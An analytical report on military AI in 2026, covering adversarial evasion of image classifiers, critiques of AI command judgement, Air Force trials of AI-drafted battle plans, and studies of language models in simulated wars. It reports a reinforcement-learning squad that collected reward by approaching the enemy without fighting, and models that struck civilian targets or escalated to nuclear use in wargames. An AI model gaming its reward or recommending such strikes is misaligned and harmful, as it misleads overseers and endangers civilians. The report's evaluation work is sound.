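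Opponents also change the conditions on purpose. In 2026 Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on supply trucks as Ukrainian drones struck roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL in *Zebra Trucks* that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. A person can still recognise the trucks easily, but developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. They may already have done so, as later photographs show a truck with black-and-white swirls. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, said Ukraine was also continuously adapting but declined to give specifics. Without recognition rates from the field, it is not known how well the paint works.

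Developers can't solve this just by making the classifier more general. Military and civilian vehicles share these roads, so a looser definition of a military truck would catch more of the striped military trucks but also more lorries carrying food. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned that a model trained on military buses shouldn't also flag school buses.

An enemy can also change the scale of an attack. Israel's Iron Dome has reportedly stopped about 90 per cent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. Kuntz notes that these attacks were limited and that any defence becomes saturated at some number and rate of incoming missiles. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends on the volume of fire, which the attacker controls.

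Finally, goals and rules of engagement change during an operation. Suppose a planning tool ranks courses of action mainly by speed, and at noon the two governments agree a ceasefire. The bridges, roads and units are where they were, but the plan that ranked best in the morning may violate the ceasefire in the afternoon. This is concept shift, because what counts as a good plan has changed, and it can happen whenever a government changes its goals. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders treat the use of such software as reversible, and adjust or end it when facts on the ground change. This depends on someone noticing that a change affects the software, at a time when staff are likely to be busy.

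### Lindsay's argument about institutions

The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks these difficulties have a common cause. His argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) starts from economics. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, including predictions that fill in a missing fact, such as what an object in a picture is, but it does not supply the judgement. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

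In commerce, common standards keep data comparable, laws and contracts make other people's behaviour fairly predictable, and a company usually knows what it wants. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak. The combatants have no authority above them and good reasons to lie, and factions within each side disagree about aims and limits. The conditions that produce wars therefore also make AI less reliable. Lindsay expects opponents to make these conditions worse by corrupting data and by moving the conflict to regions and kinds of target outside the system's training.

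In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence program because he thought nobody could write dependable software for it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could prove wrong on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. A headquarters in a long war has time, so his objection is much weaker against software that Ukrainian engineers can retrain to recognise each new paint scheme.

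Lindsay also checks whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning. The table's last column compares his findings with the headquarters software of 2026.

| Favourable condition | Lindsay on war | Headquarters software in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Rare | Present for ammunition forecasts, absent for enemy intent |
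| Large sets of past examples | Each war has unique features | Less important, as general models need few examples of a given task |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are vague and disputed | Still a problem |
| No long reasoning or common sense needed | Most command decisions need both | A much weaker objection to general models |
| No need to explain the decision | Commanders demand reasons | Models give reasons, which may not be how they reached the answer |
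| Tolerance for error | Often present, but not in a hostage rescue | Depends on the task |
| Little change over time | Change is constant | Still a problem |
| No physical skill needed | War is physical | Mostly irrelevant |

Better models help least with unclear feedback and rapid change. A model that writes software can check its work within seconds, because a program either runs or crashes. A military plan gives much poorer feedback, and a headquarters that scored its planning software by battles won would partly be measuring luck. Pfaff (2026) observes in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a false correlation.

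### Can a system that learns from the past exercise judgement?

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic for command. Machine learning is inductive: it draws general patterns from many cases. Command requires abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to its best explanation. A staff officer who hears engines at night behind a quiet sector has to think of possible reasons for them, and the right one may never have occurred before. Hunter and Bowen hold that induction cannot substitute for abduction, so neither more data nor more computing power would help.

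*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, raises the same concern about induction. It retells an apocryphal story in which officials feed their data on Vietnam into a computer, ask when they will win, and return after the weekend to a card that reads "You won in 1965." The story mocks the habit, much older than machine learning, of counting what is easy to count and assuming the rest will follow.

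Hunter and Bowen are also wary of evidence from simulators. In 2020 an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. They agree with Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, who objected that a simpler threat had fooled the program after it became too used to complex ones. This is an odd case of distribution shift, because the unfamiliar opponent was the easier one.

Pfaff rejects the claim about logic and argues that AI is especially useful for abduction. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too widely spaced for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation might be a feint, or might be protecting something valuable such as air defences. The software then searches radio signals and supply movements for evidence of either. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates how soldiers and software could divide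 the work but doesn't show that any fielded system can sustain this. But it exposes a gap in Hunter and Bowen's reasoning, because the way a model learned doesn't determine what it can produce afterwards. People also learn from past cases, and some become good at explaining new ones.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have an answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, where analysts may be unable to tell whether they have found the answer. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, and an operator can check the result against the picture. Nobody can check a course of action before trying it, so a platform's good record at identifying vehicles is a poor reason to trust its plans. Deception makes mysteries harder, because a competent enemy works to make the wrong explanation the most plausible. A model that ranks explanations by plausibility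 would then put the wrong one first, and many intelligence officers would make the same mistake.

### How the arguments hold up in 2026

AI systems have changed a great deal since these critics described them. Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow AI", models built for one kind of task, and their notes dismiss general AI as science fiction with no research program that could lead to it. Lindsay also called artificial general intelligence science fiction. Today's general models routinely handle tasks nobody specifically trained them for. An officer can give one an unfamiliar order and a strange patrol report, ask for five explanations and the evidence that would separate them, and get a usable answer. The quality of such answers now has to be measured, as in the US Air Force's experiments with AI-drafted plans, and an argument from the nature of logic can't settle it in advance.

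General models also make some concept shifts easier to handle. An image classifier that labels white pickups as militia vehicles needs new training data to correct the error. With a language model, an operator can explain in one sentence that families have been leaving in white pickups on the northern road since Tuesday. But somebody still has to learn this and write it down, and the model has to keep applying it through hours of work. If no report mentions the families, a more capable model has no advantage over a less capable one. The enemy's next choice also stays uncertain. In a comparison by Probasco and colleagues, thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next.

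People fail in unfamiliar conditions too, so a fair comparison is between a staff with an AI tool and the same staff without it, in the same bad conditions. Pfaff describes a headquarters without AI in which separate sections go through sensor data by hand, compare notes in meetings, and miss an anomaly or find it only after the enemy has moved. He admits that this example is a deliberate straw man, but experience can mislead officers in much the way that old training data mislead a model, especially officers whose last war was against a weaker enemy.

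The software has two disadvantages in that comparison. First, people and models have different weaknesses, as the striped trucks show, so a staff that hands over all its image analysis loses human review, the only check that would catch the painted trucks. Second, a widely used model makes the same mistakes wherever it is used, so all the headquarters that rely on it are likely to miss the same truck. Tired analysts make somewhat different errors from one another, and some will notice what others miss.

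The third reply is that much staff work is stable, and Lindsay agrees. He expects AI to do best in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and some intelligence analysis, where procedures and regulations keep tasks much the same from week to week. The Pentagon's experience fits this so far, since much of the work on GenAI.mil is paperwork. But even this work can be less stable than it looks. A form for reporting ammunition stocks looks the same in a siege as in an exercise, but a forecasting model trained on exercises could badly underestimate how fast the guns will use up ammunition in a siege.

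Some combat tasks are also stable enough for AI. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced the deployment of Model 13, which a joint NATO-Ukrainian centre in Poland developed to forecast the next day's Russian drone activity. According to Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO cu care Ucraina*, the model divides a zone from 5 to 50 kilometres beyond the line of contact into cells. For each cell it estimates the intensity of strikes and reconnaissance, the threat level and its trend, and a range of possible values. It was trained on the timing, types and methods of earlier Russian flights, and on weather, terrain and distance from the front.

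These forecasts of human behaviour in war could work because the front has moved slowly, the drones come every day, and each forecast can be checked the next morning, even though the critics' arguments suggest that such predictions would go badly. Lindsay allows for such cases, writing that no war is completely unconstrained and that AI can work where a problem is well defined. The amount of repetition in a task is therefore a better guide to AI's reliability than whether the task belongs to peace or war. The repetition can also end without warning. Ukrainian commanders use the forecasts to decide where to put troops and equipment, and if Russian drone units find defenders waiting along their usual routes, they have good reason to fly elsewhere.

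## Experiments in which AI drafts tactical plans

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has timed people and software on the same planning problems in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It also estimated how many of the plans were usable and compared them with the work of trained crews. An earlier language-model system, COA-GPT (2024), took in a mission description in text or images, along with military doctrine, and returned courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025).

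### How the trials work

The Air Force built the trials around the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the running of an operation in progress. Each decision feeds into the next. A battle manager decides whether an object requires action, then chooses a weapon or other means, then plans the supporting aircraft, jamming and timing. The three trials in 2025 covered these steps one at a time.

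A typical trial runs for two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Coders from several companies and a team from the host squadron write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The coders revise the software as the managers try it out.

DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with the first step. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with software from four companies and the military team. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate close to theirs.

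The order of the runs may account for some of the gain in speed, because by the second scenario the crews had practised and the coders better understood what the task required. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but a trial in which half the crews used the software first would show how much practice contributed.

### Faster plans with subtle mistakes

DASH-2, an experiment in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team built tools that ranked the options. A single task could require a bomb on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force crews know less well. In the final runs, crews with the software competed against crews without it, according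 to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The algorithm generated ten courses of action in about 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three, but not all of the algorithm's options were viable. For example, Claude said the software might choose a heat-seeking infrared weapon when cloud would hide the target. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks.

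Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that such mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones. Anyone would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission. But the infrared weapon may be an excellent choice under a clear sky, so to reject it, a reviewer has to remember the forecast and know how the weapon's seeker works.

Official accounts of DASH-2 give very different ratios. The crew took 16 minutes, 120 times as long as the software's 8 seconds. The software also produced ten options to the crew's three, so its output per second was 400 times the crew's, the figure Breaking Defense used. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. An airman at the same event said the process took about 10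 minutes without software.

Neither officer defined his measure. Claude may have timed the algorithm alone, while Ohlund's ratio may include the time the crew took to read the list and choose. If so, a 16-minute task would take about a minute with software, most of it spent reading. The counts of options vary because the tools differed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, a hundred times the crew's three. Ohlund's thirty could be an average across all the teams.

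Reading 300 options at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, which is too long in the middle of a battle. The tools therefore ranked the options by the commander's intent and the state of the battle, and the crew's result depends mostly on the first few. The Air Force has not published how often those were right. It has said that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 options for a problem are invalid, thirty times as many as people would produce at the same error rate.

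The long lists did help one of the battle managers, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger. He told DefenseScoop that he would normally send a crewed reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but the trial made him consider a satellite, which would put no crew in danger. He doubted that he had the training to use the other services' equipment fully, so he was least able to check the software's suggestions where they were most useful to him.

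Conventional optimisation software can also match weapons to targets, so AI tools could be compared with it as well as with people. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* found that AI typically did worse than such methods on well-defined problems but could respond better when the environment changed. The published DASH results compare the new tools only with crews, so they don't show whether older, more predictable software would have done as well.

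### DASH-3 and its 97 per cent

In September 2025 six companies and a military team went on to test software that drafts full courses of action, working with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

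This result was much stronger than DASH-2's because the best software beat the crews on quality as well as speed. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund attributed part of the difference to memory. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under time pressure, the operators forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. Real headquarters also receive more information than their staffs can absorb, so this advantage could carry over to them.

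Ohlund also described several reasons for caution. The comparison sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against the human operators in general, at 48 per cent. Picking the best tool after the test overstates its accuracy. If, to use invented numbers, seven equally good tools were each right 85 per cent of the time in the long run and judges scored 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would be expected to score about 93 per cent. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer who chose the winning tool should expect it to score below 97 per cent next time. The Air Force did not publish an average for the tools or a score for the best crew.

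The winning company's developers had also carefully standardised the figures, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form the algorithm could use. The 97 per cent therefore reflects both the software and skilled human preparation, while the reported time of under a minute covers only the software's part.

The operators worked under harder conditions than usual. Most had trained for air operations, but they had one hour for problems that also involved space, the sea and electronic warfare. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked without their normal classified networks and performance data, because getting new software approved for use with them could have taken months. The organisers used unclassified approximations instead and deliberately put the operators under stress.

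Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A crew that plans familiar air missions with its own equipment would probably do better than 48 per cent, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. In a large war, however, inexperienced people would have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, and the trial reproduces those conditions well. The information it supplies is less realistic, because a real headquarters doesn't receive everything relevant in 20 consistent pages.

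Weather is a more serious gap. The simulation could not fully represent it, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trial, stressed its importance but admitted that it might be hard to code for. Two months earlier, Claude had given a failure to consider cloud as his example of a bad plan. Because the trial included so little weather, its scores can't show whether the tools had stopped making that kind of mistake.

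In its accounts, the Air Force also doesn't identify the judges, explain how they distinguished viable plans from failed ones, or say whether they knew which plans came from software. A viable plan could still be unfinished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

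### From one step to thirteen

Generating courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Suppose software did all thirteen, each was right 97 per cent of the time, and errors at different steps were independent. The whole chain would then be right with probability

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67 per cent of the time. One plan in three would contain at least one error, even though every step had an excellent score.

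If people get each step right 48 per cent of the time, the same formula gives them one chance in 14,000 of getting all thirteen steps right. Air forces plainly do better than that. The 48 per cent comes from a difficult step in an unfamiliar setting, and crews notice and fix one another's mistakes as they go. The formula therefore shows the risk of leaving a chain of steps unchecked, but it is a poor predictor of how a working headquarters would perform.

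Checks between the steps would make the final plan more likely to be right. If reviewers found and corrected two-thirds of the errors at each step, the error rate per step would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and all thirteen steps would be right about 88 per cent of the time. But thirteen two-minute reviews would add 26 minutes to every plan, so a headquarters would have to choose which steps most needed human review.

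When each of the thirteen steps is right 97 per cent of the time, the chain is right more often if the errors occur together. It would be right 97 per cent of the time if all the steps failed in the same cases, perhaps because they shared a faulty map, but only 61 per cent of the time if no two steps ever failed in the same case. Shared errors are harder to catch, however, because a reviewer who uses the same faulty map will approve every step. They also produce bad plans in batches. Software that ignores cloud, for example, may do well for months and then fail repeatedly during one overcast week.

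Some researchers are building checks on plans into the software. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into a sequence of actions, and a separate component tests the plan against a simulated opponent. In simulation, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut average operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that planned in one step. Because the system changes how plans are written as well as how they are checked, these figures don't isolate the effect of the checks. A simulated opponent can expose only the weaknesses that its designers allowed it to exploit.

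The Air Force began linking its own tools in May 2026, in a two-week trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that six companies and the squadron's coders took part, members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time, and four allied countries observed. Each simulation combined three tools from different teams, one for each step in the 2025 trials, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all three steps would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

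Linking tools creates errors that testing each tool alone can't reveal. One company's software might count an aircraft as available when it has fuel, and another's only when it also has a crew. Each would be correct by its own definition, but together they could assign a mission to an aircraft without a crew. The laboratory's program is supposed to give the tools a common set of terms, and Ohlund said the tools exchanged data seamlessly.

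The published evidence on MASH is thinner than for DASH-3. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do a task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour that it had taken to do once a week earlier. But during that week the team had also gained practice, and the developers had adapted their tools to the scenario. The operators served as expert evaluators and told the developers sitting behind them what to fix. This is a sensible way to build software, but it makes the evaluations less reliable because the operators were judging a product they had helped design. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the early trends matched the previous trials but that the analysis was still under way. The Air Force has not said what share of the plans from the three-step chain were viable, a figure needed to test the compounding argument.

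### A squad that learned not to fight

The DASH tools drafted plans for aircraft and ships. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) described a prototype for the leader of a small infantry unit, who may have only a few hours to plan and no staff. The prototype copies the leader's map, with friendly and enemy positions, into a simulator, where a program searches for a good plan by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives points for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more.

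Corbett, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, tested one mission, in which a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a simulated copy of a training village in California. The software ran on a desktop computer worth $4,000 to $5,000, with the simulation at 50 times normal speed, and had to finish within six hours. No human planners took part. Corbett tried five versions of the training.

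| Version | Minutes | Average reward | Enemy killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 229 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 155 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 209 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 212 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer casualty rewards | 211 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five versions met the time limit, but none achieved the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors required for success. The three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody. Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on routes that were better than similar ones but far from the best.

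More specifically, the squad may have landed no shots because it could earn as many points by approaching the enemy as by winning. It earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy killed, so a complete victory over ten soldiers without loss was worth 9.5. It also earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and a run could last 5,000 steps. If the squad made one decision per step, it could collect up to 10 points just by approaching, without risking the penalties for casualties. That would explain an average reward of about 8 with no shots landed. An officer who watched only the rising reward would have thought the training was going well.

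The result is evidence against one method, reinforcement learning, which Corbett concludes is probably insufficient on its own for leaders in the field. It has little bearing on language models, which don't have to learn infantry tactics from random movements before each mission. Corbett proposes starting the program from the leader's own plan and letting it look for improvements, but he has not yet tested this. The simpler function, replaying a planned route to estimate movement times and engagement ranges, worked for a single squad, but the simulated soldiers could not take cover in buildings, scout ahead or call in artillery, and the prototype did not use the simulator's weather effects. A study with real leaders has yet to be done.

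### Looking up doctrine without a network

Headquarters can't always reach a large commercial model, because secret networks are often cut off from the internet and an enemy may jam the connection. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for the Brazilian Air Force that runs on a laptop. It searches military manuals for passages relevant to a question, gives the best few to a small language model, and cites the answer's sources. In a pilot study published in September, they tested it on the kind of reference work that planners depend on, but it did not draft any plans.

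Four experienced image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual for identifying electronic equipment such as radars, with the manual in front of them. Three got every answer right and the fourth got eight. They took 15 to 42 minutes, with an average of 26.5. The AI system also got eight right, in 7.1 minutes.

The system's score of eight out of ten equalled only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. Because the test had only ten questions, a system with that score could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

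The model took 7.1 minutes when it answered each question with a single letter. When it had to justify each answer in two to four lines, it again got eight right but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, who had the same score. An analyst who needs to check the model's reasoning would therefore lose much of the time saved. The smallest of the three models did worse when asked for reasons, getting five answers right instead of seven.

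The models were small and, by late 2026, rather old, so newer ones would probably do better on the same laptop. A more serious limitation is that no analyst has yet used the system in the study. Analysts rated the mental demand of writing a reconnaissance report by hand at 6 out of 7, and the researchers plan to repeat the task with the assistant.

### What a fixed briefing leaves out

In a timed trial, the clock usually starts when the problem is ready for the planner. In a battle, somebody first has to learn that the situation has changed and enter the change into the system. Suppose a report of a damaged runway takes 12 minutes to reach the staff and the software. At the DASH-3 speeds, people would take another 19 minutes to draft a new plan, for a total of 31 minutes. The software would take one minute, and if people then spent five minutes checking its plan, the total would be 18 minutes.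 The software would draft the plan 19 times as fast as people, but the whole response would be less than twice as fast.

Faster planning could still decide the outcome. If the situation changes every 25 minutes, a plan that takes 31 minutes to produce is out of date before anyone can use it. Timed trials give good evidence that software can remove one source of delay, and DASH-3 shows that it can do so without lowering quality when the information is clean. The trials can't measure how much of the total delay comes from that source, which varies with the state of communications and the quality of the reports.

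The Air Force has started to make its scenarios less stable. At the next DASH trial, the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. A photograph from Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* places the trial in July 2026. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The Air Force has released no figures on how the tools performed. Such trials will be harder to score than DASH-3, because experts can disagree about which plan was best when no answer is perfect.

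An unannounced change is also harder to handle than an announced one. A fixed briefing is true by definition, so a tool that stores all of it has a large advantage over a tired officer. But suppose the briefing gives a missile an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, and the enemy has since installed a better jammer. The tool will still use the 80 per cent figure in every plan. An officer who has forgotten the figure but heard two pilots complain about misses may choose a better weapon. To test for this, organisers could make one figure in the briefing false halfway through a run, leave the evidence in the pilots' reports, and measure how long crews with and without the software keep relying on the old figure.

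## Experiments on language-model advice and the officers who receive it

Bad advice from a language model does harm in a headquarters only if someone acts on it. The Air Force's timed trials measured how many of the software's plans were viable. They did not measure whether a model would give the same advice if an officer reworded the question, or how often crews would approve a bad plan. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately. They put models in charge of simulated countries and record how the models' choices vary, and they give people a mixture of right and wrong advice and record which advice people follow.

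### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models choose targets that the law of war protects. In the scenario, a country called Oceana has launched a surprise offensive against its neighbour Eastland, causing more than 400 casualties within a day. One model plays both governments and four others for 14 turns. Each turn, every government picks up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from peace talks to air strikes.

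Drinkall ran the war 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. To look for regional bias, Drinkall set ten of each model's runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and changed nothing else.

Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian target as a breach. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on how the military advantage compares with the expected civilian harm. Each dual-use and civilian target also had a harm score, the average death toll of three especially deadly attacks on targets of that kind between 2015 and 2024.

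| Model | Wars with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war | Average harm score, turns 1–4 | Average harm score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | Two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | One-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | One-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA was clearly more likely than the other two models to attack a civilian target at least once. The number of such attacks differed significantly only between LLaMA and Gemini, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 82 per cent more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. Ten wars per model in each region are too few to rule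 out smaller effects.

Six governments with three actions each per turn can take up to 252 actions in a simulated war. Assuming they used all of them, strikes on civilian targets made up about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's choices and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's. Choosing at random would have produced more than 40 such strikes per war, so the models mostly avoided these targets. But a commander can't use an adviser that proposes bombing a hospital or a refugee camp even once in every few hundred suggestions.

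The harm scores are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths. They come from the deadliest attacks in the records, and the paper's main text and appendix differ on whether a score of 86 belongs to a refugee camp or a school.

Attacks on civilian targets also became more frequent as the wars went on, with at least one government making such an attack in 2.5 per cent of early turns and 25.3 per cent of late ones. Drinkall sees this as a risk for planning tools that work through many rounds. But the simulated situation also worsened as the governments bombed one another, so the trend may be a response to the war rather than to the length of the session.

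The set-up probably caused some of the violence. The instructions made each model the "decision authority" of a nation and told it to act as if its choices had real consequences for human lives, but they did not mention the law of war. Oceana's profile described most diplomacy as a stalling tactic. Drinkall acknowledges that including so many strikes in the list may have encouraged aggression.

### What newer models do

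These experiments date from 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries through a 14-day crisis. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that the one without training on human feedback escalated most. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by changes in the scenario's wording. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 later models, and that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

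Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and then secretly chose an action from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude reached or passed the rung for tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession.

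GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the conditions. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical rung in 17 per cent of games and lost every game. With one, it reached that rung in every game and won three-quarters of them. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, some of them just before GPT-5.2 struck. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it a cautious adviser. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

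*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation, and the researchers varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were much more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

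GPT-5.2 therefore looks restrained in one study and reckless in the other. The measures differ, since a rung above tactical use on Payne's ladder may be only a threat, and a game gives a model many chances to escalate. But the game also had an opponent who kept escalating and, in some scenarios, a set time at which defeat was certain. An army would have to decide which study more closely resembles its intended use.

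### Asking the same question twice

Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 25 per cent for DeepSeek and 72 per cent for Gemini. A rate of 43 per cent is compatible with fairly consistent answers, because a model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. On 67 per cent of prompts, at least four of the five answers agreed. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not know.

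Consistency is no guarantee of restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

The wording affected some models' choices. When Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. The order of the options also had an effect. On arms-control questions with two possible answers, Llama picked whichever came second 65 per cent of the time. The researchers shuffled the options to keep order from distorting the averages, and they don't consider position a major concern overall, but averaging doesn't help a user who reads a single answer from Llama.

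Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear choices was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Region had little effect in Drinkall's simulated wars, but these used invented countries and changed only the region's name. The direction of the effect also differs between studies. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain.

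Such differences may reflect real policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has a no-first-use policy, which the models mentioned in a quarter of their answers for China in a smaller follow-up test. A staff that uses a model to play the enemy in a wargame wants it to reflect such differences. But if the staff wants advice on its own river crossing, the enemy's nationality should affect the recommended site only if it affects how the enemy would fight.

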